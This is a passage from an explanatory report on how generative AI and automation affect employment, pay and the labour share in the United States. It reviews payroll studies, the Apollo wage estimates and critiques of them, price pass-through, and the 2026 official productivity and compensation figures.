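Surveys avoid these problems, but workers can report only the AI they know they are using. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a minimum. A survey of customer service agents also misses chatbots that answer customers before an agent sees the question, and this use is the most likely to reduce the number of agents.

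Small samples add more error. Bick and colleagues report results for occupations with as few as 20 respondents. One of their most surprising figures is that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI. With 20 respondents, the true share could be anywhere between about 27% and 71%.

A worker's exact occupation explains less than 20% of the differences in who uses AI, so even a perfect ranking of occupations would miss most of the variation among workers. Two clerks with the same job title can differ more in their use of AI than the average clerk differs from the average cook.

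Better-paid people tend to start using AI first, so comparing the pay of users and non-users directly would be misleading. In a survey of 1,005 American workers described in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), those who embraced AI earned an average of $81,526 and those who resisted it earned $65,645, but managers and other high earners were probably more likely to adopt it.

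### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026. They sorted the employees' occupations into five groups by exposure score.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to generative AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations.

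Employers hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations highly exposed to generative AI as in the least exposed ones. A call centre would produce this pattern if it did not replace everyone who left.

Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it for help. This is consistent with the idea that automation and assistance affect employment differently, though the evidence relies on chat logs to tell the two apart.

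According to ADP Research, the first version of the study, in 2025, found that early-career employment had fallen in occupations including customer support. The 2026 version also looks separately at occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed, and the gap extended to workers as old as 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

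Pay changed much less than employment. Average base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, and starting pay for young recruits was not clearly linked to exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises, at all ages.

ADP's pay figures cover base pay, which leaves out overtime, bonuses, commission and tips. They would not change if a call centre cut its agents' earnings by raising their bonus targets.

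The ADP payroll sample also has more large firms and manufacturers than the country, and fewer shops, hotels and restaurants. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the employment gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percentage points and could be zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data for the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

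### Apollo's estimate of lower pay

Edlich and Slok conclude that AI is holding down wages instead of removing jobs. They call an occupation highly exposed if at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance, appear in Claude chats. Of the 321 occupations with the necessary data, 11 qualify. They compare how average inflation-adjusted pay changed between 2015–2022 and 2023–2025 in those 11 occupations with how it changed in the other 310.

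| Highly exposed occupations | Change in real pay relative to less exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| All 11 | −6.7% |
| In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations | −10.7% |
| In the highest-paid quarter | no clear difference |
| Sales and office work | −7.3% |
| Service work | −24.3% |

The 11 occupations employ about 5.8 million people. Edlich and Slok estimate that these workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. If that were right, it would be the clearest evidence so far of who benefits from generative AI.

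The study found no statistically significant effect on total employment, but this is not strong evidence that jobs were safe. The central estimate is a fall of about 6%, with a margin of error from a fall of roughly 21% to a rise of 11%. Analyzed separately, service work and the second-lowest-paid quarter both had large, statistically significant job losses.

### Problems with the Apollo figures

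The service-work estimate describes medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes, and not cleaners, waiters or care aides. Medical transcription is the only one of the 11 highly exposed occupations in the official service groups, and it employs 0.03% of American workers. Edlich and Slok urge caution because the estimate comes from a small sample, but their examples of the occupations concerned include waiters and childcare workers, who are in the comparison group.

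The main result also changes when the definition of "highly exposed" changes:

| Share of tasks needed to count as highly exposed | Estimated effect on real pay |
|---|---|
| 40% | −1.9% |
| 50% | −6.7% |
| 60% | −1.7% (could be chance) |

The main estimate is more than three times as large as either of the other two, although Edlich and Slok say it lies between them. If AI were lowering pay, the effect should generally grow as the definition becomes stricter. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% moves financial analysts, database architects, software testers and statistical assistants into the comparison group, and most of the estimated pay loss disappears.

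The pay calculation also gives each occupation equal weight, whatever its size. Customer service agents make up almost half of the workers in the highly exposed group, but they count no more than database architects, who make up about 2%.

The choice of base years may matter even more. Edlich and Slok's appendix lists how pay and employment in each occupation changed between 2022 and 2024:

| Occupation | Real pay, 2022–24 | Employment, 2022–24 |
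|---|---|---|
| Customer service agents | +2.6% | −5.3% |
| Data entry keyers | +3.2% | −14.0% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −1.5% | −11.5% |
| Computer programmers | −6.1% | −17.2% |
| Average of all 321 occupations | +0.4% | +1.5% |

Real pay fell by an average of 0.9% across the 11 highly exposed occupations, so the gap with the full list is about 1.3 percentage points, far smaller than 6.7. Pay for customer service agents and data entry keyers rose faster than average while their numbers fell, the reverse of the study's conclusion. The main estimate also uses 2025 data, so some of the difference could come from that year.

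The rest probably comes from before 2022. Suppose pay in a comparison job rises steadily from $20.00 an hour in 2015 to $21.40 in 2022 and then stops, while pay in an exposed job stays at $20 throughout. The pay gap between the two jobs doesn't change after 2022. But the comparison job's pay is then 3.4% above its 2015–2022 average of $20.70, so the exposed job appears to have fallen behind by that amount. Starting a study in 2015 can therefore make an old divergence look like an effect of AI.

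凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) summarises in Chinese a CNBC report in which other economists raised related doubts. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks AI could be pushing down pay in some jobs but considers the Apollo sample too small to support a convincing conclusion. He adds that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers. Part of the pay gap would then come from raises in less exposed jobs.

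Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group, partly because many occupations still make little use of specialised AI tools. But he sees growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. He expects American workers to feel the effects more through pay than through unemployment, because they change jobs often and have a weak safety net.

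### Other results from 2026

Most other recent studies find little effect on average pay, but several find weaker demand for particular workers. A European Central Bank study of the United States, reported by Mallett (2026) in *AI Boom Yet to Alter Labor Force or Wages, Says Report*, found that jobs at high risk of replacement by AI grew about 15 percentage points less than low-risk jobs between 2019 and 2025, but that the risk had no significant effect on wage growth. Because the comparison starts in 2019, it also includes any effects of the pandemic on those jobs.

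In February 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found no direct link between AI exposure and overall wages, but it found signs of greater pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience, according to 凤凰网. *Practice Makes Perfect* (October 2026) estimates how AI exposure has changed the extra pay that comes with each year of experience. The effect switches between positive and negative at a certain level of experience, so an average over all workers could hide opposite changes.

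Researchers disagree about whether generative AI has raised or lowered employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that Johnston and Makridis found higher employment through 2024 in American industries exposed to AI, while Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers in such industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be true if firms grew by adding experienced staff. Some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before ChatGPT.

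Employers report few layoffs. Apollo's *AI is retraining workers not replacing them* (2026) cites an August survey by the New York Fed in which 34% of service firms using AI were retraining staff and 4% had laid people off. Layoffs would also be low if firms mainly hired fewer people, because leaving a vacancy unfilled is not a layoff.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. More expensive borrowing makes firms postpone expansion, and a hiring freeze hurts people looking for their first job more than those who already have one. This could reduce young people's employment even if AI had no effect.

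Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether higher interest rates explain the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI. They used estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. Adjusting for these differences left the gap almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points. Jobs that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much higher rates reduced office hiring. But the gap kept growing as rates later stabilised and fell.

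Pandemic hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Some of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but relative employment was back near its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points or so came afterwards.

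The pandemic distorts pay comparisons in a different way, because the fast wage growth in restaurants, shops and warehouses after 2020 went mostly to jobs with little exposure to AI. A clerk whose raises only kept pace with inflation would fall behind a cook even if nobody in the clerk's office used AI. The distortion is probably greatest for the lowest-paid quarter in the Apollo study, because much of the comparison group there is likely to be service work.

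Remote work and schooling are other possible explanations. New staff may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so firms may be reluctant to hire beginners for remote jobs, many of which are also exposed to AI. One study using online professional profiles and job advertisements found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

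Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the estimated effect of AI on young workers' employment, from about 18 percentage points to 9. Students who missed school during the pandemic may have been less prepared for office work, and the adjustment may correct for that. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Poorer schooling cannot easily explain why AI-exposed jobs that need no degree lost young workers too.

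### When the mix of workers changes

Customer service agents' real pay rose by 2.6% between 2022 and 2024, while their numbers fell by 5.3%. Part of the pay increase may have come from employers not replacing beginners who left, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise. For example, if an occupation has 80 experienced agents on $23 an hour and 20 beginners on $18, the average is $22. If only five beginners remain, the average rises by 3%, to about $22.70.

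Average pay can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut. If employers move their most skilled agents into jobs with new titles, the average for the old job category drops. Across the whole economy, 凤凰网 reports that high-paying technology and professional firms have been laying people off while hotels, restaurants and health care have supplied most of the new jobs. This shift lowers average pay whether or not AI caused the layoffs.

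Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate these changes from real raises and cuts. The closest American data are ADP's records for workers who stay with one employer, which show base pay growing slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. These records leave out laid-off clerks who now work in shops and school-leavers whom call centres would once have hired.

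## Price, profit and pay data: who receives the gains

Payroll records show what employers pay their staff, but not what they charge customers or keep as profit, so they can't show who received a productivity gain. Economists therefore also use price data, company accounts and national statistics. These sources cover whole industries and countries, but they rarely separate the gains from automation from gains from other sources, such as better products.

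### How much of a saving reaches the price

Competition largely decides pass-through, the fraction of a cost saving that reaches customers. If every firm in an industry saves $1 a unit and the firms undercut one another, the price falls by about $1. A firm with no rivals will also cut its price, because a lower price brings in more buyers, but it keeps part of the saving. In the simplest textbook case, where sales fall steadily as the price rises, its most profitable price is

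price = (lowest price at which nobody buys + cost per unit) ÷ 2

Suppose a phone company with no rivals spends $10 a month on each customer and would lose its last customer at $30. It charges $20. If automating its helpline cuts that cost to $9, it lowers its price to $19.50, so customers get half of the saving.

Measured rates often fall between these two cases. Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, estimated that manufacturers passed on 70% of changes in their energy costs. De Loecker, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Prices, Markups, and Trade Reform*, found that after India cut its import tariffs, manufacturers' costs fell by about 31% but their prices fell by only about 18%.

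Evidence on machines themselves is scarcer. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that those that added more robots became more productive and cut their prices. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, measured prices and profits at the same time, using French manufacturing records. A 10% increase in automation went with these changes:

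| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Profits | +7.8% |
| Sales | +3.7% |
| Employment | +2.8% |
| Prices | −0.5% |

Assuming a firm had been making $10 profit on every $100 of sales, its owners would gain about 78 cents and its existing customers about 50 cents. The French equipment data mix automated machines with ordinary ones, but owners and customers both gained.

No comparable study covers shops or restaurants. The estimates from California's fast-food chains measure how prices responded to a cost increase, and firms may respond differently to a saving.

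### What innovators keep

A firm that gets a better machine before its competitors can charge close to what they do and keep most of the saving until they buy the same machine. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated how much innovators keep over the whole life of an innovation. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are those a firm earns because it has something new. The alchemist in the title is an inventor who learns to make gold and expects to sell it at the old price, although the new supply will push the price down.

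Nordhaus examined US businesses from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept much of what they created, profits should have exceeded the normal return on capital when productivity grew quickly. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain. They kept roughly 7% of the gain at first, and competition then reduced their profit by around 20% a year.

Suppose a program saves the economy $1 million a year. Its inventor earns $70,000 in the first year, $56,000 in the second and about $45,000 in the third. After 15 years the inventor has earned about $338,000 of the $15 million saved, or 2.3%.

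The estimate depends on the normal return on capital that Nordhaus chose, and a lower one would count more of the observed profit as a reward for innovation. The method also treats measured productivity growth as the result of innovation, although some of it comes from other sources. The data end in 2001, before most of the recent fall in workers' share of income. A software company whose customers can't easily switch may lose its advantage more slowly than the average firm did in the twentieth century.

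The remaining 98% goes to "consumers", a group that includes both the clerk who loses a job to the program and the owner of the firm that employed the clerk. Nordhaus's result is strong evidence that inventors don't take most of the gain, but much weaker evidence that workers whose jobs change are better off.

### Whether lower prices reach poorer households

Price cuts help low-paid workers only if they apply to things those workers buy. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Jaravel (2019) used barcode data from American shops and found that from 2004 to 2015 prices rose about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly for households with incomes above $100,000 than for those below $30,000. Over 11 years that adds up to a difference of about 7%.

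Jaravel argues that as high incomes grew, firms launched more products for richer households, and these competed with existing products and held down their prices. Poorer households bought more from product lines with fewer new products. Low-paid workers therefore faced faster price rises than higher earners, while their pay also fell behind.

The study covers groceries and other packaged goods, which are a minority of household spending, and it measures new products rather than automation. Cheaper phone service or flat-pack furniture might help poorer households more. But these households also spend much of their income on rent, and automation has so far done little to make housing cheaper.

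### The share that goes to owners

Official statisticians measure the split between workers and owners with the labour share, the part of the value produced that employers pay out as wages and benefits. The rest covers profits, interest, taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The United States has quarterly figures for businesses outside farming from 1947:

| Period | Labour share |
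|---|---|
| Late 1960, the peak | 66.2% |
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| 1990s, average | 61.7% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since the start of 2020, average | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The 1960 peak comes from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), the averages from S&P Global (2026), the early 2000 figure from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and the latest figure, the lowest in the series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). With US output at about $30 trillion a year, a change of one percentage point in workers' share is worth roughly $230 billion, or about $1,700 for each private-sector employee.

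Another official measure gives a lower number. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the country. This measure leaves out the pay of the self-employed, and its income total includes the rent homeowners would pay to live in their own homes. The Bureau's measure includes the self-employed, but it assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Both measures have fallen to or near a record low.

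Loukas Karabarbounis also documents the fall in countries other than the United States and in various industries, according to an abstract that Jayakumar (2026) reproduces in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*.

### Automation, superstar firms and monopsony

In the task model, automation lowers the labour share directly, because the owners of the machines receive the income from tasks that workers used to do. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains only about half of the differences between industries in how far the labour share has fallen.

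Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) propose one in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. The largest and most productive firms in an industry usually spend less of their income on staff, partly because fixed costs such as a head office do not grow with sales. If those firms win customers from smaller rivals, the industry's labour share falls even if no firm changes how it treats its workers. Suppose small shops pay out 70% of the value they add and a big chain pays out 45%:

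| Chain's share of the industry | Small shops' labour share | Chain's labour share | Industry's labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 45% | 65% |
| 50% | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |

Using US census records from 1982 to 2012, Autor and colleagues found that most of the fall in the labour share came from a shift in activity towards firms with low labour shares. The labour share of the typical firm hardly fell. The overall labour share fell most in industries where the biggest firms had gained the most market share.

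Automation could still contribute to that result. Hubmer and Restrepo point out in *Not a Typical Firm* that automating has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more sales. Large firms would then automate while the typical firm did not, and the industry's figures would look much like those that Autor and colleagues found. If a supermarket chain with self-checkouts takes customers from a grocer who still employs cashiers, economists would count the lost income as an effect of both automation and the shift of sales to larger firms.

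Monopsony power may also hold down the labour share, although there is better evidence that it is large than that it has grown. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, estimated that workers at the average US factory receive 65 cents of each extra dollar they bring in. By their measure, employers' power over pay fell from the late 1970s until the early 2000s and has risen sharply since, which roughly matches the timing of the labour share's decline.

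In *Labor Market Power*, Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the trend. They infer monopsony power from how far a few employers dominate hiring in each local area. This dominance declined between 1977 and 2013, which they estimate added 4 percentage points to the labour share. The two studies measure different things. Factories also employ fewer than a tenth of American workers, so growing monopsony power in manufacturing could have little effect on the national figure.

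GDN Online lists weaker unions and better-paid factory jobs moving abroad among the causes of the long decline. The shares attributed to each cause can overlap, as they can for wage inequality.

### Who owns the machines

Low-paid workers own little capital, so capital income does little to offset a lower labour share for them. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of shares and mutual funds.

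The task models described earlier assume that machines have a constant cost, so they can't address this problem. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, people save more when returns rise, but only up to a point, because fortunes break up over time. Firms that want more machines must therefore offer savers a permanently higher return.

If the return on capital rises from 5% to 6%, a clerk with $10,000 in savings gets an extra $100 a year, and an owner with $5 million gets an extra $50,000. The owner can reinvest most of it, so the gap in wealth widens each year even if every wage stays the same. Part of the productivity gain also goes to the higher return, which leaves less to raise wages, so pay at the bottom can stagnate for decades while the economy grows.

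Interest rates fell for most of the period since 1980, which seems to conflict with the claim that automation raises the return on wealth. Moll and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the return on business capital, which includes the reward for taking risks and rose relative to the return on safe assets such as government bonds. They conclude that automation can account for part of the growth in income and wealth inequality. The size of that part depends on how strongly saving responds to returns, which economists find hard to measure over several decades.

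### What workers get when their firm does well

Firms share some of their gains with staff. To measure how much, researchers need firms that became more profitable for a reason unconnected with their workers or the local labour market. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, linked US patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and workers. They compared firms whose first application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose first application it initially rejected, within the same technology and year. Before the decisions, the two groups had followed similar trends.

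Because most patents are worth little, "Who Profits from Patents?" predicted each one's value from details known when the firm applied. Patents in the top fifth by predicted value raised the firm's surplus (profit before interest, tax and depreciation, plus pay) by about $12,400 per worker per year and pay by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar. Patents with lower predicted value had no detectable effect on firms or pay, which makes it less likely that the gains arose because the patent office favored better-run companies.

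The average hides large differences:

| Workers at a firm with a valuable patent | Change in yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +$3,700 |
| Staff there since the year of the application | +$7,800 |
| Best-paid quarter | +$8,100 |
| Other three quarters | none detectable |
| New hires | none detectable |
| Men | +$5,900 |
| Women | none detectable |
| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | +$2,200 |

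Staff who had been at the firm since the patent application and stayed got about 61 cents of each dollar of the gain. When the economists left out inventors, the figure was 48 cents, so other staff also shared in the gain.

Kline and colleagues explain the pattern by the cost of replacing workers. They estimate that losing an established employee costs one of these firms about as much as a new recruit earns in a year. The firm pays established employees more so that they don't leave, and the groups whose pay rose most were also the most likely to stay. The firm gains little from paying new recruits more than the going rate.

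This is bad news for most clerks, cashiers and call-centre agents, whose employers can replace them quickly. If the agents in the earlier call-centre example received 30 cents of the $1 saved on each issue, they would earn about 69 cents more an hour, a raise of 3.5%. Based on the patent results, that money would go mainly to supervisors and long-serving staff.

The firms in the study are small, with a median of 17 employees, and their patents stop others from selling the same product. An ordinary employer that buys a standard machine has no such protection, and competitors may soon force it to pass on the saving to customers. Kline and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in surplus per worker raises pay by about 3.5%, but many earlier studies found a smaller response. At the Dutch firms that adopted robots, pay rose about a quarter as much as output per hour, which is fairly close to Kline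 and colleagues' estimate.

### Has pay stopped following productivity?

For three decades after the Second World War, the pay of ordinary American workers grew almost as fast as output per hour. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, calculated in the 2021 edition of *The Productivity–Pay Gap* that productivity then rose by 61.8% between 1979 and 2020, while hourly pay and benefits for typical workers rose by 17.5%. Typical workers are production workers and staff who don't supervise others, about 80% of private-sector employees.

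Critics have questioned how the Institute and others measure pay, including how they adjust it for prices. Statisticians adjust output for the prices of everything businesses produce, including machinery, but they usually adjust pay for the prices of what consumers buy. Consumer prices have risen faster, which makes pay growth look slower. Martin Feldstein argued in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) that pay and productivity should be adjusted with the same price index, and found that average pay then grew at about the same rate as productivity from 1970 to 2006.

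The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both price indices, so the effect is easy to see. These are changes since 2017 for all US businesses, calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release:

| Measure | By 2025 | By the second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +18.1% | +20.2% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell | +14.0% | +12.5% |
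| Hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices | +10.1% | +9.5% |

In 2025 the gap between productivity and pay was 8 percentage points when pay was adjusted for consumer prices and 4 when it was adjusted for business prices. Both figures are correct. Adjusting for consumer prices shows how much more a worker's wage will buy. To see whether owners are taking a bigger share, pay has to be adjusted for business prices, and the gap that remains is the fall in the labour share.

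Another disagreement is over benefits. Employers have spent a growing share of their pay budgets on health insurance and pensions, so a comparison based on wages alone exaggerates the gap. This objection applies to many newspaper charts but not to the Institute's figures, which include benefits. Its estimate may even overstate the pay of the lowest-paid, since many restaurant and shop workers get few benefits.

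The choice between average and typical pay makes the largest difference. Suppose nine workers earn $20 an hour and their manager earns $120, so the average is $30. If the manager's pay rises to $150, the average rises by 10% while the other nine get nothing. If productivity also rose by 10%, the labour share would stay the same. The American economist Jared Bernstein makes a similar point in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (econjared), that the share can rise because the highest earners did well while low earners fell behind.

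Feldstein's result is about average pay, so it doesn't contradict the Institute's result about typical pay. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay*, Bivens and Mishel (2015), two of the Institute's economists, broke down the gap that opened between productivity and median pay from 1973 to 2014. They attributed roughly 30% of it to the price indices, more than half to growing inequality among workers, and only about a tenth to the shift of income towards owners. Much of what clerks and cooks missed out on therefore went to better-paid employees.

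### Whether faster productivity growth still raises pay

A gap between two lines on a chart does not show that productivity has stopped helping workers. Stansbury and Summers (2018) tested this in *Productivity and Pay* by asking whether American pay grew faster in the years when productivity did. In simplified form, they estimated

pay growth = constant + b × productivity growth + effect of unemployment

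"Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?" by Stansbury and Summers estimates that, since 1973, an extra percentage point of productivity growth has gone with an extra 0.7 to 1 points of growth in average and median pay, and 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and non-supervisory workers. An estimate of 1 would mean that pay growth rises one for one with productivity growth, and 0 would mean that the link has broken.

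Pay can fall behind productivity even when the two are strongly linked, because the constant may be negative. For example, if b is 0.8 and the constant is −0.8, productivity growth of 1% leaves pay flat, while growth of 3% raises pay by 1.6%. Pay lags behind productivity in both cases, but workers are much better off in the second.

Stansbury and Summers estimate that if productivity had grown as fast after 1973 as in the quarter-century before, median pay would have been about 41% higher by 2015. Keeping pay inequality at its 1973 level would have raised median pay by about 32%, and keeping the labour share at its 1973 level would have raised it by about 4%. The 41% estimate is the least convincing, because faster growth from a different technology might not raise workers' pay in the same way.

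They also argue that their results are evidence against technology as the main cause of the gap between pay and productivity. If it were the main cause, the gap should have widened most when productivity grew fastest, and they found little sign of that.

A weak point of this argument is its assumption that a technology powerful enough to lower workers' pay also raises productivity a lot. So-so automation can lower pay without raising productivity much, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation added almost nothing to US productivity between 1980 and 2016. So-so automation could widen the gap steadily whether growth is slow or fast, and this test would not detect it.

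### The American figures for 2026

The latest official figures look bad for workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, which was already a record low, and reported 52.7% for the third. Over the year to the third quarter, profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7% and their labour cost per unit fell 0.8%.

What happened to pay depends on the measure. This table compares the changes after inflation over the year to the third quarter, or to September, with the growth of output per hour:

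| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.4% |
| Pay and benefits per hour, average of all workers | +0.7% |
| Wages, with the mix of jobs held fixed | −0.6% |
| Average hourly earnings | −0.7% |
| Average hourly earnings, production and non-supervisory workers | −0.6% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) gives the wage figure for a fixed mix of jobs, and its *Real Earnings* (2026) gives the earnings figures. The fixed-mix measure had fallen 0.4% over the year to June, so real wages were falling slightly faster by the autumn. Average pay and benefits rose partly because benefits grew faster than wages.

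The labour share began its long fall around 2001, two decades before ChatGPT, though some economists link the figures to AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) takes that date from a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the fall since the pandemic with earlier ones. It found that the share moved with the business cycle much as it had before, and that shifts of activity between parts of the economy contributed about as much as in earlier periods. A new cause is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain the figures.

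Productivity growth has other explanations too. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits investment in equipment and research, and the time workers have had to learn the jobs they moved to after the pandemic (Marketplace, *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026). Indeed Hiring Lab's *Q2 productivity and costs release* (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause among several.

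The recent drop in the labour share owes more to prices than to productivity. The share changes by approximately

growth of hourly pay − growth of output per hour − growth of business prices

Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, pay and benefits per hour in US businesses rose by 3.5%, output per hour by 2.1% and business prices by 4.7%. The labour share therefore fell by about 3.3%, or nearly 2 percentage points. Productivity growth was close to its average since 1947. Unusually, businesses raised prices more than three times as fast as their labour cost per unit, which rose by 1.4%. If AI cut costs that year, customers as a group had not yet received the saving through lower prices. Higher taxes or equipment costs could explain some of the price increase, but profits per unit also rose, by 17.8%.

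Estimates for a single quarter are also unreliable. The Bureau first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then revised the figure to 4.9% a month later.

Pay and productivity can be only loosely connected in the short run. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter, while real pay and benefits per hour rose by 1.7%. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019, so industrial robots can't have caused the national speed-up in productivity growth.

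The effect of bargaining power is clearer in the pay data than that of technology. Over the year to September, wages of union members in private firms rose by 4.3%, faster than the 3.7% rise in consumer prices, while those of other workers rose by 3.0%. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from contracts that set raises in advance.

If AI were the main reason for weak pay, pay should have risen least in the occupations most exposed to it. The Bureau's quarterly figures to September add up to a rise in pay and benefits of about 2.7% for sales and office workers, a group that includes most clerks. The rise was about 2.9% in nursing homes and other residential care, where AI can do little of the work, and about 3.6% for managers and professionals, many of whom use AI heavily.
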